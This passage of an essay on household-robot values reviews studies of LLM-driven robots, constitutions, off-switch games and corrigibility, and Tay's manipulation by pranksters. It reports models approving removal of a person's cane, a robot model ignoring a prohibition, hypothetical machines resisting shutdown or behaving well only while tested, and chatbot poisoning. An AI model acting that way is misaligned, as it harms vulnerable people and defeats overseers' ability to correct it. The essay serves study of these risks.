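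This is good evidence that stereotypes can pass from pretraining into physical actions, because the photographs contained no information relevant to the robot's task. But the evidence comes from one 2021 system, and doesn't show how strongly stereotypes would affect the actions of a 2026 model.

In one part of *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) asked language models to make decisions a social robot might face, such as what facial expression to show someone, how far away to stand and whom to trust. They varied only the description of the person. Models labelled "mute" people as untrustworthy, for example, but not "able-bodied" people. One model proposed that the robot show disgust towards people described as Christian, Muslim or Jewish.

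In the other part, the researchers asked whether a robot should carry out harmful instructions. Every model failed, and the models overwhelmingly approved of a robot taking away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Several also accepted instructions to photograph people in the shower without their consent, or to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife.

Companies had already trained several of these models to refuse harmful requests, but that training had evidently not carried over well to robots. The cane example suggests one reason. Moving a stick across a room is an ordinary task, and it is harmful here only because someone needs the stick to walk. A model that has learned to recognise dangerous requests mainly from alarming words could easily miss the harm.

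The models answered in text rather than by moving a robot, and they are well behind those of late 2026, so a newer model may do much better on the same questions. Almost any language model can explain why someone might need a cane, but these failures are a reason not to assume that a model with broad knowledge of human life will apply it when choosing an action.

### What robot models prefer at home

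In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) studied ordinary situations in which the possible actions are all acceptable but favour different values. Their test, RobotValues, contains 8,707 household scenes and 59,612 candidate actions.

The researchers based the fictional scenes on the age, country, health, job and household size of real people who had answered the World Values Survey, which covered 64 countries. They combined each person's details with a room and a time of day, and had a language model write a scene in which a household robot must make a choice. For each scene, a model proposed 17 actions, each meant to favour a different value, such as privacy, honesty or efficiency. A model then wrote how everyone affected might react to each action, and used those reactions to identify the value that the action served most. Finally, an image generator drew the scene as the robot's camera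 would see it.

Another model removed scenes and actions that seemed unrealistic or reckless, and one of the researchers spent about 30 hours checking the remaining images. Of the original 16,000 scenes, 54% remained.

In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could clean up the water so that nobody slips, try to comfort her, or leave her alone.

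| Action | Norm that the action favours |
|---|---|
| Mop up the water | Safety |
| Ask the woman whether she would like the robot to sit with her | Consideration |
| Leave quietly and come back later | Privacy |

The researchers first asked each model to pick the most appropriate action. They did this five times per scene, with the actions in a different order each time. If the model chose to mop the floor, safety got one win over consideration and another over privacy. The researchers then used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn these wins and losses into a score for each norm.

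The ten models had broadly similar preferences. Safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing) scored highly. Privacy and security (here, protecting sensitive information) scored poorly. Han and colleagues find this worrying because other studies show that privacy affects whether people are willing to have a robot at home.

This worry is reasonable, but the evidence that the models give privacy too little weight is weaker than it looks. The researchers told the model that wrote the actions to produce one for every value, even values that fitted the scene badly. If privacy is barely at stake when someone spills water, it is sensible for a model to ignore it. Later checks removed many poor actions, but probably not all. The study also doesn't compare the models' choices with those of people in the same scenes, so we can't tell how often a person would have chosen privacy.

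In the next, more demanding test, the researchers told the models which norm to prioritise and checked whether they chose an action that served it. In the hallway example, a model that would normally mop the floor might be told to prioritise consideration, and the correct choice would then be to offer to sit with the woman.

| Instruction | Correct choices, ten models | Correct choices by picking at random |
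|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the norm behind the model's usual choice | 65% to 80% | About 35% |
| Prioritise a different norm | 13% to 25% | About 20% |

When the instruction conflicted with what a model would normally do, the model chose wrongly about 80% of the time on average, which is about as often as if it had picked actions at random.

The instruction may have had more effect than that comparison suggests. In the harder test, the models' usual choices served a different norm from the one they were told to follow, so a model that always repeated its usual choice would have scored close to zero. The average score was about 19%. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky, though, because even when the instruction matched their usual choice, the models picked an action that served another norm about a quarter of the time.

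Misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the failures. Even when a model correctly identified, in a separate question, which norm each action served, it followed a conflicting instruction only 16% to 29% of the time, depending on the model. This fits the distinction between representing a value and acting on it. More specific instructions helped a little. When they described a value in detail, such as gentle deference to support an elderly person's independence, the models followed conflicting instructions about 25% of the time on average.

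Extra training helped much more. Han and colleagues trained one of the models, a small version of Qwen3-VL from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 70% of the scenes. On scenes left out of the training, the share of conflicting instructions it followed rose from 18% to 78%, so its original preferences were evidently not hard to change.

However, the model may have learned partly how the labelling worked. Language models labelled each action with the value it served, and one of them then sorted those values into ten norms, so a choice counts as "correct" if it matches these labels. A program can become very good at predicting another program's labels without becoming much better at serving people. Two researchers did check about a hundred examples at each main stage. They agreed closely with the automatic checks of the value labels, but less closely with the overall decisions about which scenes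 were good enough to keep.

Results on other tests partly support this suspicion. On a set of written questions and answers whose value labels came from people's survey scores, the extra training raised accuracy only from 48% to 53.5%. The improvement suggests that some of what the model learned was general, but most of the gain was limited to RobotValues.

The ten models are also a limited sample. All are open models that roboticists use, and most are small enough to run on a robot's own computer. The researchers left out Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 because running it on more than 8,000 images would have been too expensive and slow. The results are therefore a warning about the small models that a cheap household robot might use, but the study didn't test the best models available in late 2026.

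### The same model family in a different setting

Pretrained models may not generally favour safety and fitting in. Chen and colleagues gave three language models 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit, where people had asked for advice about work, friendship and relationships. In one, a woman wonders whether to move to a city or stay in her small town. A model had labelled the value behind each option, in this case fulfilment and stability. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 800 and accepted 92% of the labels.

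All three models consistently preferred options that served exploration and growth over those that served kindness and connection with others, in advice on both careers and friendships. About 92.5% of their choices stayed the same when the order of the two options was reversed, so these preferences were fairly stable.

The two studies used different models and different lists of values, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But they suggest that a pretrained model doesn't apply the same values everywhere. A model might fit in with a family's routine when it controls a robot, but advise the daughter to leave home when she asks it about a job. Testing a model's values as a chatbot is therefore a poor substitute for testing the robot it controls.

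### Robot constitutions

One way to correct what a model has learned is to give it written rules. Google DeepMind tried this in *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), a system in which a language model proposed tasks for a fleet of robots. The model's prompt included a "robot constitution", partly inspired by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Some of the constitution's rules prohibited tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances.

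Such rules are easy to understand, but they are too broad for a home. A rule against doing anything involving animals would stop a robot from feeding the cat as well as from putting it in the oven. Writing the exceptions by hand would bring back the problem that value learning was supposed to avoid.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models write the rules from images of real surroundings and from hospital reports of injuries. The models first generated undesirable situations, then rules that would prevent them. If a report described a toddler who pulled a kettle off a counter by its cord, a model could write a rule that a robot must not leave a cord hanging over the edge of a counter.

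Next, a model looks for cases in which the rule would give a bad result and amends the rule with the necessary detail. For example, the rule about cords might need an exception for a kettle that an adult is using. The researchers could also condense many rules into a shorter, more general constitution, and they compared constitutions of different lengths. Shorter constitutions are easier for people to check but have room for fewer exceptions.

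During use, the robot's model receives the constitution along with a proposed action and decides whether the action violates it. The researchers tested this on the ASIMOV benchmark, a large collection of situations and questions about which actions are undesirable, made from the same kinds of sources. With the best generated constitution, the model's verdicts agreed with the benchmark's answers 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or with constitutions that people had written. The researchers also showed that a robot could use a constitution to reject actions that violated it.

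This is a real improvement, but the model's answers still differed from the benchmark's on almost one question in six. Generated rules may also have an advantage on a benchmark built from similar material, because a constitution based on injury reports is likely to cover the same kinds of injury as the questions.

The approach has one clear advantage over relying on pretraining alone, because people can read a rule about kettle cords, object to it and delete it, as with Tesla's written rule for rolling stops. In this respect it resembles Kim and colleagues' proposal to give machines explicit principles, except that here the rules come from data.

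Turning injury reports into rules assumes that a robot ought to prevent injuries, which is hardly controversial. But the choice of source also affects which harms the constitution covers. Hospitals record injuries such as burns and broken bones, but have no reason to record that a robot read someone's diary or showed disgust at a visitor's religion. Rules generated from their reports would do little about the weak preference for privacy in RobotValues or the discrimination that Hundt and colleagues found. Images of homes could prompt some rules about privacy, but only if the model that writes the rules identifies the privacy risk.

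Constitutions worked but the instructions in RobotValues did not, even though both put written text in a model's prompt. However, a model with a constitution has to reject a bad action, while a model in RobotValues had to choose one acceptable action over another that it would normally prefer. Rejecting bad actions is probably easier. If so, a written rule may keep a robot from doing something dangerous but not make it serve a particular family's priorities.

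### Later versions of ASIMOV

Later tests are closer to what a robot has to do. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues test whether models understand common-sense facts about physical safety, such as that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child. They use generated images and videos as well as text, so a model has to detect the danger before it can apply a rule.

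ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind introduced with its July 2026 models, tests the reasoning model as part of a working system. Among other things, it measures whether the reasoning model refuses to use the control model unsafely. Parada calls the July reasoning model the company's safest so far at following safety constraints and at dealing with people nearby. It is better at detecting people, and it can stop the robot safely if someone comes too close. Standards for robots that work alongside people require this kind of stop, so here too an important part of the robot's good behaviour comes from a rule that people wrote.

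Google DeepMind doesn't rely on any one of these measures. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The comparison holds only if the safeguards fail in different cases. Suppose a reasoning model misses 10% of harmful actions, and so does a second model that checks its decisions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful actions will get past both. But if both learned from much the same text and neither recognises that taking away a cane is harmful, the second model adds no protection in that case. Limiting the robot's grip force wouldn't help either, since a robot can take a cane without gripping it hard.

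## Can a robot tell when to stop and ask?

A robot that sees nothing wrong with taking someone's cane could still avoid the harm by asking first. McOwan suggested to Quartz that a robot should ask when it is unsure whether an animal belongs in the microwave. Researchers have since shown why a robot should ask when it is unsure of people's values, and how it can measure its uncertainty. Their methods handle ordinary ambiguity fairly well, such as an instruction that could refer to either of two bowls, but they help much less when a robot is confident and wrong.

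### Why uncertainty gives a reason to ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off. The robot tries to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows how much the action is worth to them.

Suppose a household robot finds a box of old drawings next to the recycling bin. There is a 60% chance that the family wants the box gone, in which case throwing it out is worth +10, and a 40% chance that the daughter wants to keep it, in which case throwing it out is worth −20. The expected value of throwing it out is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a robot that couldn't ask should leave the box alone, which is worth 0. If the robot can ask someone reliable, it will throw the box out only if the family wants it gone, so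 the expected value of asking is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when questions are free and the person is rational, asking is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. The gain over the robot's next best choice is

Δ = min{0.6 × 10, 0.4 × 20} = min{6, 8} = 6

Here 6 is the gain over leaving the box, and 8 is the gain over throwing it out without asking.

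A robot can have reason to ask even when it expects the action to be good. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* gives the example of a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room that could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to the robot's owner, with an average of +10. If every value in that range is equally likely, asking first raises the expected value from 10 to 18, because the owner can turn down the booking if its value is negative.

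A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that is unsure what people want can instead treat a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is about to do something bad, since a sensible person would switch it off only to prevent that.

### Mistaken answers and tiresome questions

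People sometimes give the wrong answer. If the person is wrong with probability e, whichever answer is right, asking about the box is worth 6 − 14e. Asking is still better than leaving the box if the person is wrong less than 43% of the time. If the robot is already fairly sure what the family wants, the person must be much more reliable for asking to be worthwhile. The table shows what happens if the robot is 95% sure that the family wants the box gone and each question takes some time and attention.

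| Chance that the family wants the box gone | Person's answers | Cost of asking | Throw it out at once | Leave it | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Always right | 0 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | Wrong 10% of the time | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 60% | Wrong half the time | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 95% | Always right | 0 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | Wrong 10% of the time | 0 | 8.5 | 0 | 8.45 |
| 95% | Always right | 1.5 | 8.5 | 0 | 8 |

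In the last two rows, the robot does better by not asking. Sometimes this is clearly right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But the calculation depends on the 95% being accurate. If the true figure were 60%, the robot would be ignoring someone whose answer would have been useful.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that a robot can always do better by inferring what an imperfect person wants than by following their orders literally. This advantage shrinks when the robot has the wrong idea of what the person cares about, and the paper suggests that robots err on the side of obedience.

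The burden of answering questions matters just as much in a home. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes an assistant that asks for permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It would hardly ever do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless. Asking about whole plans would mean fewer questions, but people judge long plans less reliably than single steps.

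The answers a person can give the robot also matter. Suppose the robot proposes an action worth −1 to the person and has not yet proposed another worth +1. If the person can say only "go ahead" or "switch off", a robot told to switch off can serve them better by staying on to propose the other action. If the person can also say "wait", the robot no longer has that reason to disobey.

The person also needs to know what the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with code for deleting files, written for either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the person knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely.

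| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run the code?", the person should agree only on the new version, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes doesn't ask, even though the person is perfectly rational. But if it could tell the person which code it has, the person could decide correctly every time, and the average would be (3 + 5) / 4 = 2.

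A robot that stops to ask should therefore do more than beep. If it asks "Shall I heat the dish?", it should mention that the dish is metal. But more communication doesn't always lead to more asking. Garber and colleagues show that a limited exchange of information can make the best assistant defer less often.

It is better for a robot's uncertainty to match its evidence. Designers could try to encourage the robot to ask by making it less sure than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this gives the robot more reason to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

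### Turning doubt into a question

A language model can give a probability for each thing a robot might do next, but these probabilities are often unreliable. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that makes them usable. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that works out from past examples how many options a program must keep to include the right one most of the time.

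The model lists four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. Beforehand, the researchers collect calibration examples, which are similar tasks with a known right option. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly.

Suppose there are 19 calibration examples and the owner wants the robot to succeed at least 85% of the time. The threshold is the 17th-lowest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.85 = 17. If that score is 0.80, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. It acts if only one option remains and asks for help if more than one does.

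Now suppose a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, and the metal one could start a fire in the microwave.

| Option | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave the plastic bowl | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Microwave the metal bowl | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Microwave both bowls | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Put the plastic bowl in the oven | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | 0.01 |
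| What the robot does | Asks which bowl | Goes ahead |

If the new task comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 17 in 20 (85%) chance of being no higher than the threshold, in which case the right option is among those the robot keeps. This is true even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a worse model leads to a lower bar for keeping an option, so the robot asks more questions.

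Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and adjusted the threshold so the guarantee held with 99% confidence for the set they collected. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

The guarantee holds only if the new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, the person answers correctly, the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, and the robot can carry out the plan. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen, for example, has no guarantee in a home with pets. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that treating old and new cases as interchangeable is less plausible when a robot makes a sequence of decisions.

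### How well asking works

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, using many deliberately ambiguous instructions and a target success rate of 85%. They compared it with a simpler method that adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes a set level.

| Method | Chose a right plan | Completed the task | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
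| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The robot clearly did better when it could ask for help, and KnowNo achieved the same rate of correct plans as the simpler method with fewer questions. It still asked for help on about two tasks in three, which would be tiring at home, although ordinary instructions are probably less ambiguous. The guarantee does not cover execution, and the robot failed to carry out some correct plans. In a test without the robot, replacing the language model with GPT-3.5 left the success rate for plans at 87% but raised the help rate to 86%.

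Later results show how hard it is to ask less without failing more. *AmbiK* (2025), which introduced a set of ambiguous kitchen tasks, also compared several methods on KnowNo's own data with a target of 80%. KnowNo succeeded 79% of the time but asked for help 85% of the time. Two other methods, LAP and LofreeCP, asked only 31% and 27% of the time, but succeeded only 17% and 14% of the time. A method that had the model say whether it was certain asked for help 99% of the time. *CoFineLLM* (2025) took a more promising approach by training the model itself to leave fewer options, so it needed less help than other methods.

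*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and has a vision-language model compare descriptions of the results with the person's instruction. If several results remain plausible, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to guide its arm.

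The vision-language model was overconfident, especially when the instruction was vague. If asked to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand, it might favour the right-hand hole simply because all ten movements led there. Yuan and colleagues therefore had the model first list what the user might mean, including the possibility that the user is left-handed, and then judge the movements under each meaning. This worked better than telling the model to reason step by step, which made the robot ask questions nearly every time.

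When a real robot arm sorted cups into bins, adding calibrated questions to the same system raised its success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, which is only three more successes in 20 trials. People had to help during about 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when they watched and stepped in whenever they saw fit. However, the 6% counts each spoken question as a single step, so it is a poor measure of how annoying the questions were.

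A robot's success depends partly on when it asks. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot that used a learned estimate of its uncertainty to decide when to ask succeeded 6.5 percentage points more often than one that asked just as often but at random times.

Models don't reliably ask for clarification on their own. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models that had to place pieces according to a partner's instructions. GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.5 asked for clarification too rarely for the researchers to show that the models asked at the right times. Greater accuracy may not solve this. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tested how well vision-language models predicted what a person was about to do, and found that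 better predictions did not necessarily come with more reliable confidence.

### The cat in the roasting tin

Suppose the family's cat has fallen asleep in a roasting tin, and the father asks the robot to put the chicken in the oven. The robot's camera software labels the cat "chicken". The language model that plans the task receives only this label and assigns "put the chicken in the oven" a probability of 0.95. This is the only option above the threshold of 0.20, so the robot doesn't ask.

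The guarantee assumes correct descriptions, so it doesn't apply here. Even a valid guarantee would offer the cat little protection, because it concerns the average over all tasks and treats every failure alike. If one task in 10,000 involves a cat in a roasting tin, the robot could get every such task wrong and its success rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. Methods that aim to reduce needless questions may make this problem worse. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) tells the model to disregard "extreme special cases" when it lists what an instruction could mean. That is sensible for tasks involving drinks and drawers, but it could lead the model to overlook the danger to the cat.

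The off-switch calculation handles rare disasters better because it includes how bad they would be. Suppose dinner is worth 5 points, losing the cat subtracts 1,000, and the robot is 99.9% sure that the tin contains a chicken. Going ahead is worth 0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 3.995, while asking is worth 4.995 before subtracting the inconvenience of the question, so the robot should ask if that inconvenience is less than 1 point. But if it wrongly puts the chance of a cat at one in a million, the gain from asking shrinks to a thousandth of a point, and almost any inconvenience outweighs it.

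### Certain and wrong

Learning can also make a robot too confident. Suppose a family keeps a cat because they love it, but the robot considers only two possible reasons, to eat it later or to catch mice, and starts by treating them as equally likely. It expects a family that plans to eat the cat to feed it well on 80% of evenings, and a family that keeps it to catch mice to do so on 40%. After ten evenings of good meals, the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of eating the cat, and the robot is more than 99.9% sure that this is the family's plan.

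Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, explain why keeping track of uncertainty doesn't prevent this. The robot calculates which of its hypotheses is most likely to be correct, but doesn't check whether any of them is correct. A wrong model of how rational people are can have a similar effect.

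A robot like this may also ignore correction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe action is always worth 1. In 10% of robots, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the person says. These robots lose 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5 points, more than all the other cases can add.

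Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* extends the argument to a machine that has learned all it can about what people want. Such a machine has no uncertainty left that people could resolve, so it has no reason to defer to them. If a machine expects to reach that point, it may resist being switched off now so that it can finish learning. This would be fairly harmless if it ended up with the right values, so the danger is that the set of possible values it starts with leads it to the wrong ones.

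### Wider hypotheses and unfamiliar situations

In his Edge essay, Russell wanted machines to start with very broad assumptions about human values. Giving the right answer even a small starting probability can help a great deal. Suppose the robot had started with a 1% probability that the family loves its cat, and expected such a family to feed it well on 99% of evenings. After the same ten evenings, that probability would rise to about 15%. Suppose the family then paid for an expensive operation, which the robot expects from half of families who love their cat but only 1% of the others. The probability would then rise to about 89%.

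However, designers have to include the right value function among the possibilities the robot considers, or give the robot a way to construct it. Carey points out that reasoning about every possible value function is intractable, so designers must use shortcuts, and each shortcut can leave something out.

Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot check how well its best hypothesis explains what people do. In one example, a person keeps pushing the robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot has no concept of distance from the table. None of its hypotheses explains the pushes well, so it lowers its confidence in all of them and learns less from the pushes. It could also treat its low confidence as a signal to ask.

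The check works only if the behaviour looks strange under every hypothesis the robot has. Under the hypothesis that the family plans to eat the cat, ten good meals in a row would have a probability of about 11%, which is too high for the meals to be much of a warning. The operation would be a much better warning because it would look strange under both of the robot's original hypotheses. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may mistake a missing hypothesis for ordinary human error, and that this becomes more likely as its hypotheses become more flexible. Widening the hypotheses can therefore make the remaining gaps harder to detect.

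A robot could also ask whenever a situation is unfamiliar, however confident it is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that in general, a learner must either ask a mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern the learner could learn in a setting without catastrophes, the learner can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic idea as acting when the situation is close to one the robot has already asked about, and asking otherwise.

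This is probably the best general way to handle confident mistakes, because it doesn't depend on the robot's confidence in its answer. It does need a good measure of closeness, since a curled-up ginger cat in a roasting tin may look very similar to a roast chicken.

### Rules that don't depend on doubt

Designers can also build in rules that apply no matter what the robot has learned. In Carey's example, programming the robot to obey every shutdown order raises the average result from below zero to 0.9, because the person can stop faulty robots before they do harm. The benefit disappears if a faulty robot can avoid situations where the person could stop it.

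*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives safety its own reward functions, which rank strictly above the one for the task. The robot considers the task only when choosing between actions that are equally good for safety, so no number of points for dinner can outweigh obeying an order to stop. This protects against a reward function that gives too many points for dinner, but not against a robot that misidentifies what is in the tin.

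A robot may also ignore a rule given in words. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which control a robot's movements. When told not to do a task, one model completed it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Signals inside the models showed what kind of instruction they had received, but their behaviour depended mostly on the camera images. A prohibition therefore needs to be placed where it can stop the motors, such as in separate control code.

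The rule "Never cook an animal that is alive" would not have saved the cat, because the robot didn't recognise it as a live animal. A rule to ask before every use of the oven might have saved it, because the robot would ask even if it had misidentified what was in the tin. The family might have to answer one question a day. But the robot would have to include a picture of the tin with each question, and after approving a hundred chicken dinners, the father might say yes without looking at it.

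## Are such robots dangerous only through careless programming?

People other than the programmer can be careless, such as a father who approves a hundred chicken dinners without looking at the picture. Quartz attributed to McOwan the claim that robots are dangerous only if programmers are careless. In its strongest form, the claim is that robots do harm because their makers tested them too little, left out safeguards or trained them on bad data. On this view, engineers know how to avoid these mistakes, so a team that took enough care would build a safe robot.

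Careless programming explains some failures well. Quixote's shopping agent went back to stealing when a single event was missing from its stories. Harrison and his colleagues found this by testing the agent with events missing, and anyone else who ran that test would have found it too.

### Machines without bad intentions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba, argued in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014) that people who fear malevolent AI misunderstand recent progress. Machines had become better at recognising patterns, but this didn't give them intentions. A Roomba circles over a dirty patch until its sensors stop detecting dirt, but it doesn't know that people or houses exist. A malevolent machine would need both intentions and a deep understanding of people, and Brooks expected these to take centuries to develop. If machines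 have no will, it is natural to blame any harm on the people who build or use them.

Brooks's timescale now looks too long. He wrote that nobody was really trying to connect a broad understanding of the world to a robot, but the reasoning models in humanoid robots now do roughly that. Even if he was right about intentions, a machine can do harm without them, as the Roomba did when it smeared the kitten's mess across the carpet.

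Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued more directly that careful programming would be enough. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), he reviewed a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks it will be very hard to give a superintelligent machine good values. Davis thought that getting a machine to understand ethics as people now do was one of the easier problems in AI. A machine would need this understanding anyway to follow a story or manipulate anyone, and he saw no technical difficulty in making it follow the morality it understood.

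He suggested that programmers choose a group of admirable dead people and forbid the machine to do anything most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They should be dead so that the machine can't manipulate them. He also recommended running power grids with conventional, well-understood programs and giving every robot an off switch that it can't block.

Davis was largely right about machines understanding morality, since language models now judge simple moral stories well. He was too optimistic about getting them to act on that understanding. In the RobotValues tests, models often identified which norm an action served but still ignored an instruction to follow that norm. The admirable people Davis proposed as a standard also left no opinion on whether a household robot may keep video from the bathroom, although he wanted them only to set a minimum standard that would stop a machine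 from killing or enslaving people.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims. For example, Bostrom never said that a generally intelligent machine would be easy to build. Davis conceded that "something can always go wrong", and he had no objection to restrictions that would halt research far short of human intelligence. His acceptance of such restrictions suggests that he did not think care would always be enough.

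### The nanny with the dopamine drip

Richard Loosemore of Wells College went further than Davis in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), arguing that some of the best-known disaster stories are incoherent. In one, programmers tell a superintelligent machine to maximise human happiness, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure.

Loosemore points out that such a machine would know that its own reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts are vague, its information may be out of date, and it has to cut long calculations short. If it concludes that people would be happiest on a drip, and its programmers protest that they didn't mean that, their protest is strong evidence of a mistake. The machine would go ahead only if it treated its conclusions as beyond question, which would contradict its knowledge that they can be wrong.

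He blames these stories on the assumption that an AI must be a logic engine with a few explicit goals. He prefers a design he calls swarm relaxation, in which many small elements adjust to each other until they satisfy many weak constraints at once, so that no single goal could easily override everything else. He counts the roughly seven billion humans as working examples of this design.

The argument is incomplete because the programmers' protest reveals a mistake only if the machine is trying to do what they meant. A machine trying to maximise happiness as its code defines it could agree that they meant something else and still find no error in its own reasoning, so it would predict their values correctly without acting on them.

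In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Kaj Sotala conceded part of the argument, though he had previously defended MIRI's more pessimistic view. A machine has to use a lot of context to stack the right blocks, write a sonnet or discuss whether a line scans. One that interpreted "happiness" so crudely would have made equally crude mistakes in these tasks, and its programmers would have noticed long before it could put anyone on a drip.

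Sotala still defended the weaker claim that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts, partly because two sets of values can agree in every test and diverge later. Sotala once spoke to someone with strong psychopathic traits who had believed until a rather late age that people cried as a social strategy. This person had been socially successful, even charismatic, despite being completely wrong about why others behaved as they did.

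Many people may behave decently partly because others would punish them if they didn't. A robot that learned from their behaviour might learn to behave well only while someone can hold it to account. A robot whose values differ from ours might also behave well during tests so that nobody changes those values.

Sotala concluded that if some of the brightest people take the problem seriously and are cautious, they will "probably be able to crack it". This is fairly close to saying that care is enough. But the care Sotala means includes research nobody has yet completed, and a programmer isn't careless for not using a method that doesn't exist.

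Modern neural networks resemble Loosemore's swarm much more than his logic engine. They use context well, as he hoped, but they still fail in strange ways.

### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is probably the best example of harm through carelessness. Within 24 hours of its release in March 2016, pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, had started offensive conversations with it, and Tay learned from them. Microsoft executive Peter Lee wrote that the company had "prepared for many types of abuses of the system" but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack", according to Fortune (2016). Lee did not say what the oversight was.

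The danger was foreseeable. In an essay about *Chappie*, a 2015 film in which criminals raise a robot, the Brown University psychologist Bertram Malle had warned that robots allowed to learn anything from anyone may be as likely to become "brutal bullies" as saints. He suggested that programmers build in a few basic norms, such as preventing harm and being polite, and let the robot learn the rest from its community. If one person teaches it to share and another teaches it to steal, it should ask the community which teacher is legitimate.

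Basic norms of this kind could have prevented much of what Tay posted. Microsoft could also have released Tay to a small group first, or checked new material before Tay learned from it. Asking the community would have been less reliable, because pranksters were a large part of Tay's community. Malle recognised a similar danger that robots may learn a group's hostility to outsiders.

Even Tay isn't a pure case of carelessness, since Microsoft had prepared for abuse and the pranksters meant to cause it.

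### Misuse and commercial pressure

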